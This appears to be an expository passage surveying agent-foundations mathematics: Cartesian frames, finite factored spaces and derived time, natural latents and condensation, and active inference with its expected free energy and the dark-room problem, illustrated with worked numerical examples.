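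In a frame, which has no separate channel for observations, an agent observes a set of worlds if it can carry out every conditional policy based on that set. For any two of its options, it must have an option that gives the same world as the first whenever the resulting world is in the set, and the same world as the second whenever it is not. The slides *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) use the example of rain. Somebody whose only options are to take an umbrella or leave it at home can't observe rain, because neither option is "take it only if it rains". If they can also choose to take it only in rain or only in sunshine, rain becomes observable.

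No agent can both control and observe the same set of worlds, as long as its environment has at least one option. If the agent controls the set, it has one row whose worlds are all outside the set and another whose worlds are all inside. To observe the set, it would also need a row that matches the outside row whenever the world is in the set and the inside row whenever it is not. Any world in that row would then be in the set exactly when it was outside the set, which is impossible.

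### Maps between frames

A driver can take a seaside road, worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine, or a highway that is always worth 5. She then discovers a country road that is always worth 6. Her old frame maps into her new one by matching each old road and each kind of weather to itself.

In general, a map from a frame *C* to a frame *D*, called a "morphism", is a pair of functions. One function, *g*, takes each option of *C*'s agent to an option of *D*'s agent. The other, *h*, goes backwards and takes each option of *D*'s environment to an option of *C*'s environment. The two must satisfy

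*a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f*

for every option *a* of *C*'s agent and *f* of *D*'s environment, where · and ⋆ are the functions of the two frames. *D*'s agent can therefore reproduce each option of *C*'s agent.

Such a map carries over whatever *C*'s agent can ensure. If row *a* lies entirely inside a set of worlds, so does row *g*(*a*), because every world in row *g*(*a*) also appears in row *a*. The same argument works for prevention, and therefore for control, as *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* notes. But observation does not carry over. An agent whose only option is to take an umbrella trivially observes rain, because it has no two options to choose between. Its frame maps into one that adds the option of leaving the umbrella at home, and rain is not observable in that larger frame.

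We can also change how much detail the worlds contain. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild describe an agent who may ask for chocolate when the available snacks are only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If the worlds record which snack the agent gets, the frame has four different columns. If they record only how much the agent enjoys the snack, and the agent likes both fruits equally, columns that differ only in the fruit become identical. Merging them leaves two columns, for chocolate being available or not. This relates to Leonard Savage's problem of whether the best act in a simplified description is still the best in a more detailed one. Frames let us state the problem precisely, but they don't solve it.

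### Subagents and Chu spaces

The formal definition of a subagent uses a special frame, ⊥, whose agent simply picks a world. *C* is a subagent of *D* if every map from *C* to ⊥ is a map from *C* to *D* followed by a map from *D* to ⊥. Roughly, *C*'s agent affects the world only through the choices of *D*'s agent. Subagents come in two basic kinds:

- An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options, like the driver after she commits to avoiding the country road.
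- A multiplicative subagent is a member of a team, and the other members become part of its environment. Ann is a multiplicative subagent of the couple.

The Decomposition Theorem of Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild shows that these two kinds are enough to produce any subagent. We first remove some of the larger agent's options and then take one member of what remains. For example, if the couple commits to Ben voting for pizza, Ann's frame has only one column, and she can ensure pizza. By the argument about maps, a subagent with a nonempty environment can ensure only what the larger agent can.

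Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which mathematicians had already studied, so every theorem about Chu spaces also holds for frames. The theory of Chu spaces supplies rules for composing maps and ways to combine agents. In the sum of two frames, for instance, the combined agent can choose any option that either agent had. The theory also includes a duality that swaps agent and environment, so each theorem about agents has a counterpart about environments. These operations correspond to those of linear logic, in which a proof has to account for how often it uses each premise.

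Cartesian frames don't identify agents, because any matrix counts as a frame. If we swap the rows and columns of the driver's matrix, the weather becomes an "agent" that chooses between rain, cloud and sunshine. Rohin Shah warns in a summary of the framework that readers shouldn't expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

### Factored spaces and derived time

A frame still assumes that we can change the agent's option without changing the environment's. In an interview with Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant explains that he wanted to study this assumption directly. His second framework is therefore built from any number of parts that can each be changed without changing the others.

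The set of four worlds 00, 01, 10 and 11 can be factored in more than one way. We usually identify each world by its first and second bits, but we can also identify it exactly by either bit and whether the two bits match. Each of these three pairs of questions is a factorization of the set, and its answers determine the answer to the third question.

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) defines a factored space as a finite set of the form Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ. We can think of the factors as independent sources of randomness. A probability distribution "factorizes" over the space if the factors are independent under it. A variable is any function on the space, so the sum or average of two variables is also a variable.

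The history of a variable *X*, written H(*X*), is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two definitions follow from it:

- *X* and *Y* are structurally independent if H(*X*) and H(*Y*) have no factor in common.
- *X* is before *Y* if H(*X*) is contained in H(*Y*), and strictly before if H(*Y*) also contains something more.

In an example with rain and a wet pavement, the factors are whether it rains, whether the pavement would get wet if it rained, and whether it would get wet if it didn't. The history of "rain" contains only the first factor, while the history of "wet pavement" contains all three, so rain comes strictly before wet pavement.

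Derived time agrees with ordinary time in the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. In *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant uses the starting cells as factors. The history of a cell after three steps is the 7 × 7 square of starting cells around it. One cell comes strictly before another exactly when it is at an earlier step and close enough to influence the other.

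Histories can grow when we learn something, because new information can link independent factors, as the bell linked the two coins in the previous section. The factors in the history of *X* given an event must therefore determine *X* within that event, and the event must not link them to the remaining factors. For example, given that the coins match, the history of the first coin contains both coins. *X* and *Y* are structurally independent given *Z* if, for every value of *Z*, their histories given that value have no factor in common.

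### Two bits and their exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a noisy channel transmits a bit *X*, and the bit *Y* arrives. Let *V* be their exclusive-or, so *V* = 1 means the channel flipped the bit. *X* is 1 with probability 80%, and the channel flips each bit with probability 10%, whatever its value.

Can someone who sees only many pairs of bits, without knowing which bit was sent, work out which came first? The flip rate is 10% both when *X* is 1 and when *X* is 0, so *V* is independent of *X*. But *V* is not independent of *Y*, because the flip rate is about 3% when *Y* is 1 and about 31% when *Y* is 0. If the observer assumes that the independence of *X* and *V* is structural, Garrabrant's proof shows that *X* comes strictly before *Y*:

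1. H(*X*) and H(*V*) have no factor in common.
2. *Y* and *V* together determine *X*, so every factor in H(*X*) is in H(*Y*) or H(*V*). By line 1, it must be in H(*Y*), so *X* is before *Y*.
3. *X* and *Y* together determine *V*. If H(*X*) and H(*Y*) were equal, H(*V*) would lie within H(*X*). By line 1, H(*V*) would then be empty and *V* would never vary. But *V* does vary, so H(*Y*) is larger than H(*X*).

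A causal graph of *X* and *Y* alone can't show their order, because an arrow in either direction fits the data, as does a common cause. But if we add *V*, the graph *X* → *Y* ← *V* fits all the independences among the three and gives the same order. The advantage of factored spaces in this example is that the theory covers every function of the data, so nobody has to think of adding *V*.

With some other probabilities, no causal graph of *X*, *Y* and *V* is both Markov and faithful. A graph satisfies the Markov condition if every d-separation in it is a real independence, and it is faithful if every real independence is a d-separation. Suppose the sent bit and the flip are both fair coin tosses. Any two of the three variables are then independent, so a faithful graph can't have an arrow between any of them. But a graph without arrows satisfies the Markov condition only if all three are jointly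 independent, and they aren't, because any two of them determine the third.

Factored spaces cannot represent all these independences either. If they were all structural, the proof above would put each bit strictly before the other. Some of them are coincidences. If we change both probabilities to 51%, only the sent bit and the flip remain independent.

Factored spaces do better than graphs when the deterministic relationship itself causes the problem. Suppose an alarm *Z* reports whether the channel flipped the bit and is right 95% of the time. *X* and *Y* determine *V*, so once we know them, the alarm gives no further information about *V*. Once we know *V*, the two bits give no further information about the alarm. In any graph, these two separations would together imply that the alarm is unrelated to everything else, which is false. *Factored Space Models* makes this argument with the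 average of several variables instead of the exclusive-or.

A factored space whose factors are the sent bit, the flip and the alarm's error represents both independences correctly. Given *X* and *Y*, *V* is constant, so its history is empty. Given *V*, the history of the two bits contains only the sent bit, and the history of the alarm contains only its error.

### The main theorem, and how it contains d-separation

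The main theorem of Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues is that *X* and *Y* are structurally independent given *Z* if and only if they are statistically independent given *Z* in every distribution that factorizes over the space. A stronger version requires statistical independence only throughout some small region of these distributions. This is enough because independence is a polynomial equation in the probabilities, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere.

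The stronger version supports the observer's assumption about the channel. An independence that is not structural holds only for special values of the probabilities, but real data can show only that two variables are approximately independent.

The older, corresponding theorem for causal graphs states that d-separation holds exactly when the variables are independent in every distribution that fits the graph. To derive it from the new theorem, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues turn any graph of finitely many discrete variables into a factored space. Each node gets one factor for every combination of its parents' values, as the wet pavement got one factor for rain and one for no rain. The node takes its value from the factor that matches its parents' actual values.

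They prove that the distributions that fit the graph correspond one to one to those that factorize over the space. Nodes are d-separated exactly when they are structurally independent, and one node is an ancestor of another exactly when the first comes strictly before the second. The d-separation theorem is therefore a special case of the new theorem, and the link is an inclusion in the sense of the first section. The space can need many factors, since a node with ten yes-or-no parents requires 1,024. The reverse construction is not always possible, as the alarm example shows.

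This inclusion covers independence and the order of variables but not decisions, utilities or regret, so Kenton and colleagues' test for agency and Richens and Everitt's theorem don't carry over with it.

### From frames to factored spaces

As Shah describes the connection, a frame with finitely many options gives a factored space with two factors, *A* and *E*, and a function from their combinations to worlds. For the household, the factors are the two votes, and both come before dinner. This translation keeps the whole matrix, but nothing in the factored space marks Ann's vote as an agent's choice. Nobody has shown that the translation preserves the theory of maps and subagents. Garrabrant's slides list a successor to Cartesian frames as future work.

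In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant suggests a new definition of a subagent: *C* is a subagent of *D* if *C* is structurally independent of the world given *D*. For example, if a team affects the world only through its official output, then once we know that output, we learn nothing more about the world from a member's internal remarks. This resembles the earlier requirement that every map pass through *D*, but the new definition is symmetric between *C* and the world. If Ann's vote is a subagent of the couple's joint vote, with dinner as the world, then dinner is also a subagent of the joint vote, with Ann's vote as the world. Garrabrant acknowledges that the conversion may lose something, and that he is now less sure how to define an agent than he was with frames.

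Factored spaces have the advantage of a proved link to probability. Frames also yield a derived version of time, according to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, but they contain no probabilities. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild leave adding probabilities over the environment's options to future work, which would let frames express expected utility maximization. For now, frames show what Ann and Ben could ensure, but not what either should choose. Factored spaces also lack a rule for choosing.

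Neither framework describes an agent that learns. The inference about the channel starts from a known distribution, and Garrabrant says such inferences make most sense when one can repeat a trial many times. In his slides, he left open whether a program can always decide which orderings follow from a given set of independences. Shah noted that Garrabrant had not yet applied factored sets to embedded agency, which was one of their original purposes. *Factored Space Models* mentions the study of agents only as a possible use.

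### Finite spaces and possible extensions

Frames can have infinitely many options, but the theorem about factored spaces requires the space to be finite. Garrabrant gives a counterexample with infinite sequences of independent bits. The two questions are whether every bit is 0 and whether every bit is 1. In any distribution that factorizes, at least one of these events has probability zero, so the answers are always statistically independent. Yet each answer depends on every bit, so the questions should not count as structurally independent.

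Histories cause a further problem. We can ignore any finite number of bits in an infinite sequence and still find out whether it contains only finitely many 1s, but we can't ignore all of them. So there is no smallest set of bits that determines the answer.

Garrabrant has also sketched an extension for fair coins. An agent that knows nothing about a coin may give heads a probability of exactly 50%, but in a factored space the resulting independences count as coincidences. He suggests adding symmetries to the space, such as a rule that swapping heads and tails changes nothing. He doesn't expect the main theorem to hold in its present form for such spaces.

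## Natural latents and condensation: when two agents' concepts can be translated

A world-model extracted from an agent's behaviour is expressed in the experimenter's variables, but the agent may use different ones. Two recent theories, natural latents and condensation, address this problem. They are about when two agents that make the same predictions must also share the concepts behind those predictions.

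### Same predictions, different hidden variables

Suppose Alice and Bob both predict the flips of a coin. Alice thinks the coin has a fixed bias, and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Bob imagines an urn instead of a fixed bias. The urn starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". For each flip, somebody draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same kind. Both models make the same forecasts, those of Laplace's rule of succession, so no sequence of flips will favour one over the other.

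The coin's bias is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain the observations. Bob's latent variable is the content of the urn. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the general problem that models with the same testable predictions can have completely different internal structures.

In practice, concepts often do match. As Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents*, babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latents Bob uses.

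### Mediation and redundancy

Their definitions use entropy. H(*Y*) is the average number of bits needed to record the value of *Y*, and H(*Y* | *X*) is the average number still needed by someone who knows *X*. The second quantity is zero exactly when *X* determines *Y*. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two observed variables. A latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ. Equivalently, I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) = 0, where I is the number of bits that *X*₁ and *X*₂ still share once we know Λ.
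- Redundancy: each observation alone determines Λ, so H(Λ | *X*₁) = H(Λ | *X*₂) = 0.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Two well-separated chunks of the gas give almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about the other.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example in which both conditions hold exactly. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each word in a short text is then "cat" or "dog" with equal probability if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" with equal probability if it is tools. Any one word reveals the topic, and the words are independent given the topic. The topic is therefore a natural latent.

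The central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the observations determines any variable that is redundant across them. Suppose Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant. Then Λ′ is a function of *X*₁ and also a function of *X*₂. These two observations are independent given Λ, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. This is possible only if Λ′ is constant for each value of Λ, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

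The argument still works when its conditions hold only approximately. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ still share up to ε bits given Λ, and each observation leaves up to δ bits of Λ′ uncertain, then H(Λ′ | Λ) is at most ε + 2δ. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, and two natural latents over the same observations determine each other.

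### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a latent that mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" part follows from the central theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent. Once we know *X*₁, nothing else can add information about it, so it trivially mediates. Bob could equally use *X*₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. When the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent leaves few bits of Alice's latent uncertain.

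The conditions are the most general possible only in this narrow sense, because the proof relies on a Bob whose concepts are simply his raw observations. People and neural networks can't store everything they see, so weaker conditions on Alice's latent might be enough for any Bob she is likely to meet. Wentworth and Lorell claim this generality only for the case without further constraints.

The guarantee also holds in only one direction. If Bob's latent is the first word of the text, it determines Alice's topic, but the topic doesn't determine the word. The function from Bob's latent to Alice's can also be hard to find or compute. If Bob's latent is a photograph of a bicycle, it determines the bicycle's colour, but somebody still has to work out how to read the colour from the pixels. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still find out which words refer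 to which latents.

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of *X*₁ always equals some function of *X*₂, and the two observations are independent given that shared value. If two fair bits match 90% of the time, all four combinations can occur, so only constant functions always agree, and a constant doesn't explain the correlation. Alice could use the first bit as her latent and Bob the second. Each latent mediates perfectly but leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other.

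### How natural is a coin's bias?

Let the two observations be two batches of 1,000 flips of Alice's coin. The bias mediates between them exactly, because the flips are independent once we know the bias. But 1,000 flips determine a bias near one half only to within about 0.016, so redundancy can hold only approximately, and only for a coarser variable than the exact bias.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a very coarse latent, the median of the first batch, which shows whether most of its flips were heads or tails. The first batch determines this majority exactly, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from biases within about 0.03 of one half, where heads and tails are almost equally likely to be the majority. These biases make up about 6% of the prior, and each contributes up to one bit. By the central theorem,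 the bias determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound, because one of them is zero.

The majority is nearly redundant, but it doesn't mediate. A first batch with 90% heads tells us much more about the second than a first batch with 51% heads. Suppose Alice instead divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and records which one contains the bias. The two conditions then pull in opposite directions, as these approximate figures show:

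| Alice records | Bits in her latent | Bits that one batch leaves uncertain | Bits that the batches still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 intervals | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| One of 20 intervals | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The redundancy error comes from biases near the edge of an interval, so more edges increase it. The mediation error comes from differences in bias within an interval, so narrower intervals reduce it. Longer batches allow narrower intervals, and Alice's latent then carries more bits, but the two errors stay about the same size. The bias is therefore nearly natural when its error is measured relative to the information it carries, though the error in bits does not vanish.

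Bob can still translate fairly well, although his model has no variable for the bias. The content of his urn after the first 1,000 draws mediates exactly between the batches. Knowing it leaves uncertain about 0.3 of the 3.3 bits in Alice's choice among ten intervals.

The result also depends on how we group the flips. If each flip is a separate observation, redundancy fails badly, because one flip gives little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell note that their error bounds get worse as the number of observations grows, and recommend combining many observations into a few large ones.

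### Condensation: a latent for every set of observations

A single latent can't describe structure at several levels. For example, 36 points on a plane might form four clusters of nine, all with the same shape and arranged in two close pairs. All 36 points then share the cluster shape, the 18 points in each pair share a rough location, and the nine points in each cluster share a centre.

In Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025), each piece of shared information has its own latent, labelled with the set of observations it helps determine. Λ_*A* is the latent for the set *A*, and the latents whose sets contain a given observation must together determine that observation. With 36 points there are about 69 billion possible sets, but only 43 of the latents vary here: one for the shape, two for the groups, four for the clusters and 36 for the points' individual scatter.

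In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. The desk has a fixed list of questions and a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook that has at least one of the relevant tags. The arrangement is judged only by the total amount of text fetched, and less is better. A notebook on differential equations should therefore have the tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If the notebooks on those two subjects each contained a copy of the material instead, the clerk would fetch it twice for a visitor who asked about both.

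The "conditioned score" measures this cost. For a set *B* of observations, it is

Σ H(Λ_*A* | all latents whose sets strictly contain *A*), summed over every *A* that overlaps *B*.

The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a notebook always has every notebook that carries all of its tags plus others, so the notebook needn't repeat their contents. The score is at least H(*X*_*B*), the joint entropy of the observations in *B*. A condensation is "perfect" if its score equals this lower bound for every *B*.

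Kirchner uses a text of three words to compare three ways of filing the information. The first stores each word separately. The second stores the topic once under all three words, plus one bit for each word. The third stores the topic only under words 2 and 3, so the entry for word 1 has to include the topic again. These are the scores in bits:

| Question | Minimum | Separate words | Topic under all three | Topic under words 2 and 3 |
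|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the second is perfect. A model can compress well and still do badly on this measure. Suppose we generate the 36 points in sequence, each depending on all the earlier ones. Answering a question about the first point, or about all 36, then takes as little information as possible. But answering a question about the last point alone takes as much information as the whole data set, because every earlier random choice may have affected it.

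### When a perfect score is possible

In a perfect condensation, any single observation in a latent's set determines that latent, and the latents form a Bayesian network in which each latent's parents are the latents with strictly larger sets. The first condition is a version of redundancy, applied at every level.

The clusters meet this condition only roughly. One point gives a fair idea of its cluster's centre if the cluster is tight, but a poor idea of the cluster's shape. The score for a question exceeds the minimum by the uncertainty about the shape and centres that remains once we know the points the question is about.

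Some data can't meet the conditions even approximately. One example is two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or, which also posed a problem for causal graphs in the previous section. Any two of the three bits are independent, so a latent that can be determined from either of two bits alone must be constant. The only option left is a separate latent for each bit. These latents total 3 bits, although the data contains only 2 bits of information. Demski traces such failures to negative "interaction information", which arises when two variables share more information once we learn a third.

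### What two good condensations share

Eisenstat's agreement theorem concerns two perfect condensations of the same observations. For any set *A*, the latents in one condensation whose sets contain *A*, including Λ_*A* itself, together determine the corresponding latents in the other, and vice versa.

The individual latents need not match. One agent might store word 1 as "cat" and another as "the first of the topic's two words". Both entries take one bit to encode for a reader who knows the topic, so both condensations are perfect. The second entry determines the first only when combined with the topic.

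Eisenstat also proved a version for imperfect scores, in which some of a concept's information may leak into neighbouring concepts. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) tries to make that version easier to apply. It defines an "almost perfect condensation", in which any large enough part of a latent's set nearly determines the latent. If the sets also differ enough from one another, the latents of two such condensations should correspond one to one. If they don't, each latent in one condensation should still depend on only a few latents in the other. The post derives these claims only informally.

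A random walk shows why matching a few of one agent's variables to each of another's may be the best possible translation. One agent summarizes the walk by its position halfway through, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another does the same but splits each stretch slightly off-centre. Neither choice is better. No variable of the first agent exactly matches one of the second's, but a few of the second's together nearly determine each of the first's.

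Experiments have barely begun. Kirchner calculated scores for features taken from small language models, including GPT-2 small. The features came from either a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active, or principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation. On artificial data with seven hidden yes-or-no features, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score, well ahead of principal component analysis. But principal component analysis scored higher when the shared fact was which of fifty words had come first. The autoencoder had used its few permitted features on single words, while each principal component divided up the whole list. These results suggest that the score measures something real, but Kirchner did not test the theory's main claim, which is that two well-scoring sets of features agree.

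### How the two theories are related

Work posted on a forum in March 2026 proves several links between natural latents and condensation. It has not been peer reviewed, but the proofs are short entropy calculations.

Any natural latent yields a condensation. The construction labels the latent Λ with the set of all observations and stores each observation *X*ᵢ under its own label. The score for a set *B* is then H(Λ) + Σ H(*X*ᵢ | Λ), summed over the observations in *B*. If mediation holds to within ε, this score is at most H(Λ, *X*_*B*) + ε. If redundancy also holds to within ε, then H(Λ, *X*_*B*) is at most H(*X*_*B*) + ε. The score is therefore within 2ε of the minimum, H(*X*_*B*).

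In the other direction, a condensation yields a "weak" natural latent for any subset of the observations. This is the bundle of all the condensation's latents that help to determine at least two members of the subset. To within the condensation's error, the bundle mediates between the members, and they still determine it if any one of them is left out. For two points from the same cluster, the bundle contains the shape, the group's location and the cluster's centre. For two points from different groups, it contains only the shape. When the subset has two members, either one alone determines the bundle, so a weak natural latent is the same as an ordinary one.

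For larger subsets, an ordinary natural latent also requires that there be almost no information shared by only some members of the subset. The nine points of one cluster meet this condition because they have no subclusters. The full set of 36 points does not, because all 36 have only the shape in common, and the shape doesn't explain why points in the same cluster lie close together.

The result that two exact natural latents determine each other is a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem. We turn each natural latent into a condensation as above. No set is larger than the set of all observations, so the bundle for that set contains only the natural latent itself. By the agreement theorem, each latent is then a function of the other. This link is an inclusion, as defined in the first section.

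The inclusion doesn't extend to the translation theorem. The agreement theorem requires both agents to organize their information well, but the translation theorem strongly constrains only Alice and lets Bob use any mediator. Condensation has the advantage of describing many concepts at once, including those that concern a single observation.

Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. But Demski also notes that Eisenstat's own mathematics gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, up to equivalence.

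### Doubts about natural abstractions

Wentworth's wider research programme is about "natural abstractions", concepts that many different minds would arrive at independently. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect such convergence. A system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should favour the smallest mediator, and a system that must be robust to the loss of any one input should favour the largest redundant variable, and a natural latent is both. The argument is intuitive, and Wentworth and Lorell have not proved that learning systems find such latents.

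Nate Soares, a critic of the programme, discussed an objection to one of Wentworth's technical claims with him and wrote up the conversation as a dialogue. By Soares's account, Wentworth seemed to change his mind, and Wentworth said he never thought his views were importantly misrepresented. Soares had the impression that other technical claims in the programme had similar problems, though he had no equally clear account of them. Such a general doubt does little to undermine the translation theorem, which has a proof that anyone can check. It is a stronger reason to question whether the theorem applies to actual minds, which depends on whether the world contains enough natural latents and whether learners use them.

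### What both theories take for granted

Both theories start from observations that the agents share. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) describes the strategy as assuming that a few variables correspond in order to conclude that many others do. The agents must also divide their observations in the same way. Neither theory derives that division from something more basic, whereas work on factored spaces tries to.

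The shared predictions must be a single probability distribution. An infra-Bayesian agent has a credal set, whose distributions can give the same latent different entropies, so the definitions don't apply to it as they stand. Neither theory accounts for the difficulty of computation. Condensation counts the information that a clerk fetches but not the work of using it. Demski also considers the rule for fetching notebooks artificial.

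Condensation also has a version for strings of symbols instead of random variables, and the coin raises another problem there. Writing down a single flip takes one bit however biased the coin is, so knowing the bias saves no bits. Demski suggests either grouping the flips, as Wentworth and Lorell do, or letting a symbol's length depend on its probability.

Neither theory includes actions or goals. Two agents can agree about everything they observe and still disagree about what would happen if they acted differently. For instance, two AIXI agents with different dogmatic priors might both do nothing and make the same predictions about what they will observe, while one expects disaster from moving left and the other from moving right. Their shared observations would support the same natural latents, but those latents wouldn't include the beliefs that determine what the agents do.

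An agent's goal may also depend on something that isn't a natural latent. A password written on only one piece of paper fails the redundancy condition because no other part of the world reveals it, but someone may still care a great deal about keeping it secret. The translation theorem doesn't guarantee that another agent's latents contain the password. Condensation can represent it as a latent with only one observation in its set, but only if both agents already include that piece of paper in their observations.

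## Active inference: goals written as predictions

Active inference describes both an agent's beliefs and its goals as probability distributions, whereas natural latents and condensation describe beliefs but not goals. An agent's goal is a forecast of what it will observe, and the agent acts to make the forecast come true. The framework grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's "free energy principle". Its first premise, according to *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), is that agents persist only if they keep their sensory signals within viable ranges.

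### Free energy

At each step the world is in a hidden state *z*. The agent receives an observation *x* and takes an action, and the hidden state changes. The agent has a model *p*(*x*, *z*) of how likely each observation is to occur together with each state.

Suppose a creature is looking for a place to sleep and finds a cave. It gives a probability of 1/4 to the cave having a hot spring that keeps it warm. It then sees mist at the entrance, which it expects at 90% of warm caves and 30% of cold ones. The "variational free energy" of a belief *q* about the cave, after the observation *x*, is

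*F*(*q*, *x*) = Σ over *z* of *q*(*z*) · log[*q*(*z*)/*p*(*x*, *z*)] = KL(*q* ‖ *p*(*z* | *x*)) − log *p*(*x*).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first section, here between the belief and the exact Bayesian answer. The term −log *p*(*x*) is the "surprise" of the observation. The creature gave mist a probability of 45%, so with natural logarithms the surprise is 0.80. If it kept its old belief of 1/4, the free energy would be 0.93. The free energy is lowest, at 0.80, when the belief is 1/2, which is the answer from Bayes's rule.

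The surprise doesn't depend on *q*, so minimizing free energy brings *q* as close as possible to the Bayesian answer. As Levine explains, this takes less computation than exact updating because the first form of *F* doesn't require *p*(*x*), which is a sum over all hidden states.

### From a goal to a utility function

To choose actions, the agent also needs a goal distribution *g* over observations. Suppose the creature can feel only two temperatures, and its goal distribution gives 0.9 to 37°C and 0.1 to 20°C. It scores a policy by its "expected free energy",

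Σ over *t* of E[−log *g*(*x*ₜ)] − Σ over *t* of I(*z*ₜ; *x*ₜ),

and chooses a policy with a low score. The first term is the average surprise of the predicted observations, measured against the goal. The second is the information that the agent expects each observation to give it about the hidden state.

Under Levine's translation from the first section, the utility log *g* is about −0.11 for 37°C and −2.30 for 20°C, and the first term is minus the expected utility. The translation also covers rewards, because an agent can count them among its observations, but it covers only utilities that add up over time. A creature that only wants at least one warm night out of ten can't express this preference with a goal distribution for each night.

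The second term, which the translation leaves out, can change the decision. These are the creature's options for one night:

| Option | Chance of 37°C | Expected utility | Information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the cave | 50% | −1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Sleep outside under leaves | 80% | −0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Sleep in a deep, dark hole | 0% | −2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

The temperature in the cave would reveal whether there is a hot spring. Outside, wind sometimes blows the leaves away, which the creature's model treats as noise that carries no information about the hidden state. An expected-utility maximizer would sleep outside, but the creature enters the cave, even if it will never need to know about the spring again.

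An expected-utility maximizer also values information, but only if it can use it to make better choices later. If it faced the same choice on more than three later nights, it would try the cave too, since it could return whenever the cave turned out to be warm. The active inference agent values the information even if it will never use it. Doubling both utilities makes the two agents agree in this example, because expected free energy is then lower outside (about 0.89) than in the cave (about 1.52).

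*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for expected free energy, the sum of "risk" and "ambiguity". Risk is the divergence of the predicted observations from the goal distribution, and ambiguity is the average uncertainty about observations given the hidden state. This form shows that expected free energy depends, oddly, on what counts as a hidden state. If the creature's model treated the gusts as hidden states rather than noise, the ambiguity of sleeping outside would fall from 0.50 to 0, and its expected free energy from 0.54 to 0.04. The creature would then sleep outside, although its chance of being warm there would still be 80%.

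Second, the agent tries to match the goal distribution, not to get its favourite observation as often as possible. If the temperature always reveals the hidden state, a place that is warm with probability 90% matches the goal distribution and has an expected free energy of 0. A place that is certain to be warm has an expected free energy of 0.11, so the creature prefers the first place, despite its 10% chance of a cold night.

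Supporters of active inference see an advantage in deriving the information term from the theory instead of adding an ad hoc bonus for exploration. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) disputes this. They derive what they regard as the natural extension of variational free energy to future observations, and find that it discourages exploration. Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the expected information gain, so anyone who uses expected free energy still has to justify the subtraction.

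### The dark room

An agent that minimized surprise relative to its own predictions, with no separate goal, would look for the most predictable place it could find. For the creature, this is the hole, where it expects 20°C with certainty and is never surprised. Real animals don't shut themselves in dark, unchanging rooms, so minimizing surprise seems a poor account of what they do. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss this objection through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

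The usual answer is that surprise is relative to a model, and an animal's model includes expectations about its own condition. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the examples of aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar, which natural selection can supply. Staying in a dark room would soon violate these expectations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a human doesn't expect to spend long in a dark room, although a bat might. For the creature, the goal distribution makes the hole the worst of the three options. The information term provides a further answer, because an agent learns nothing where nothing changes.

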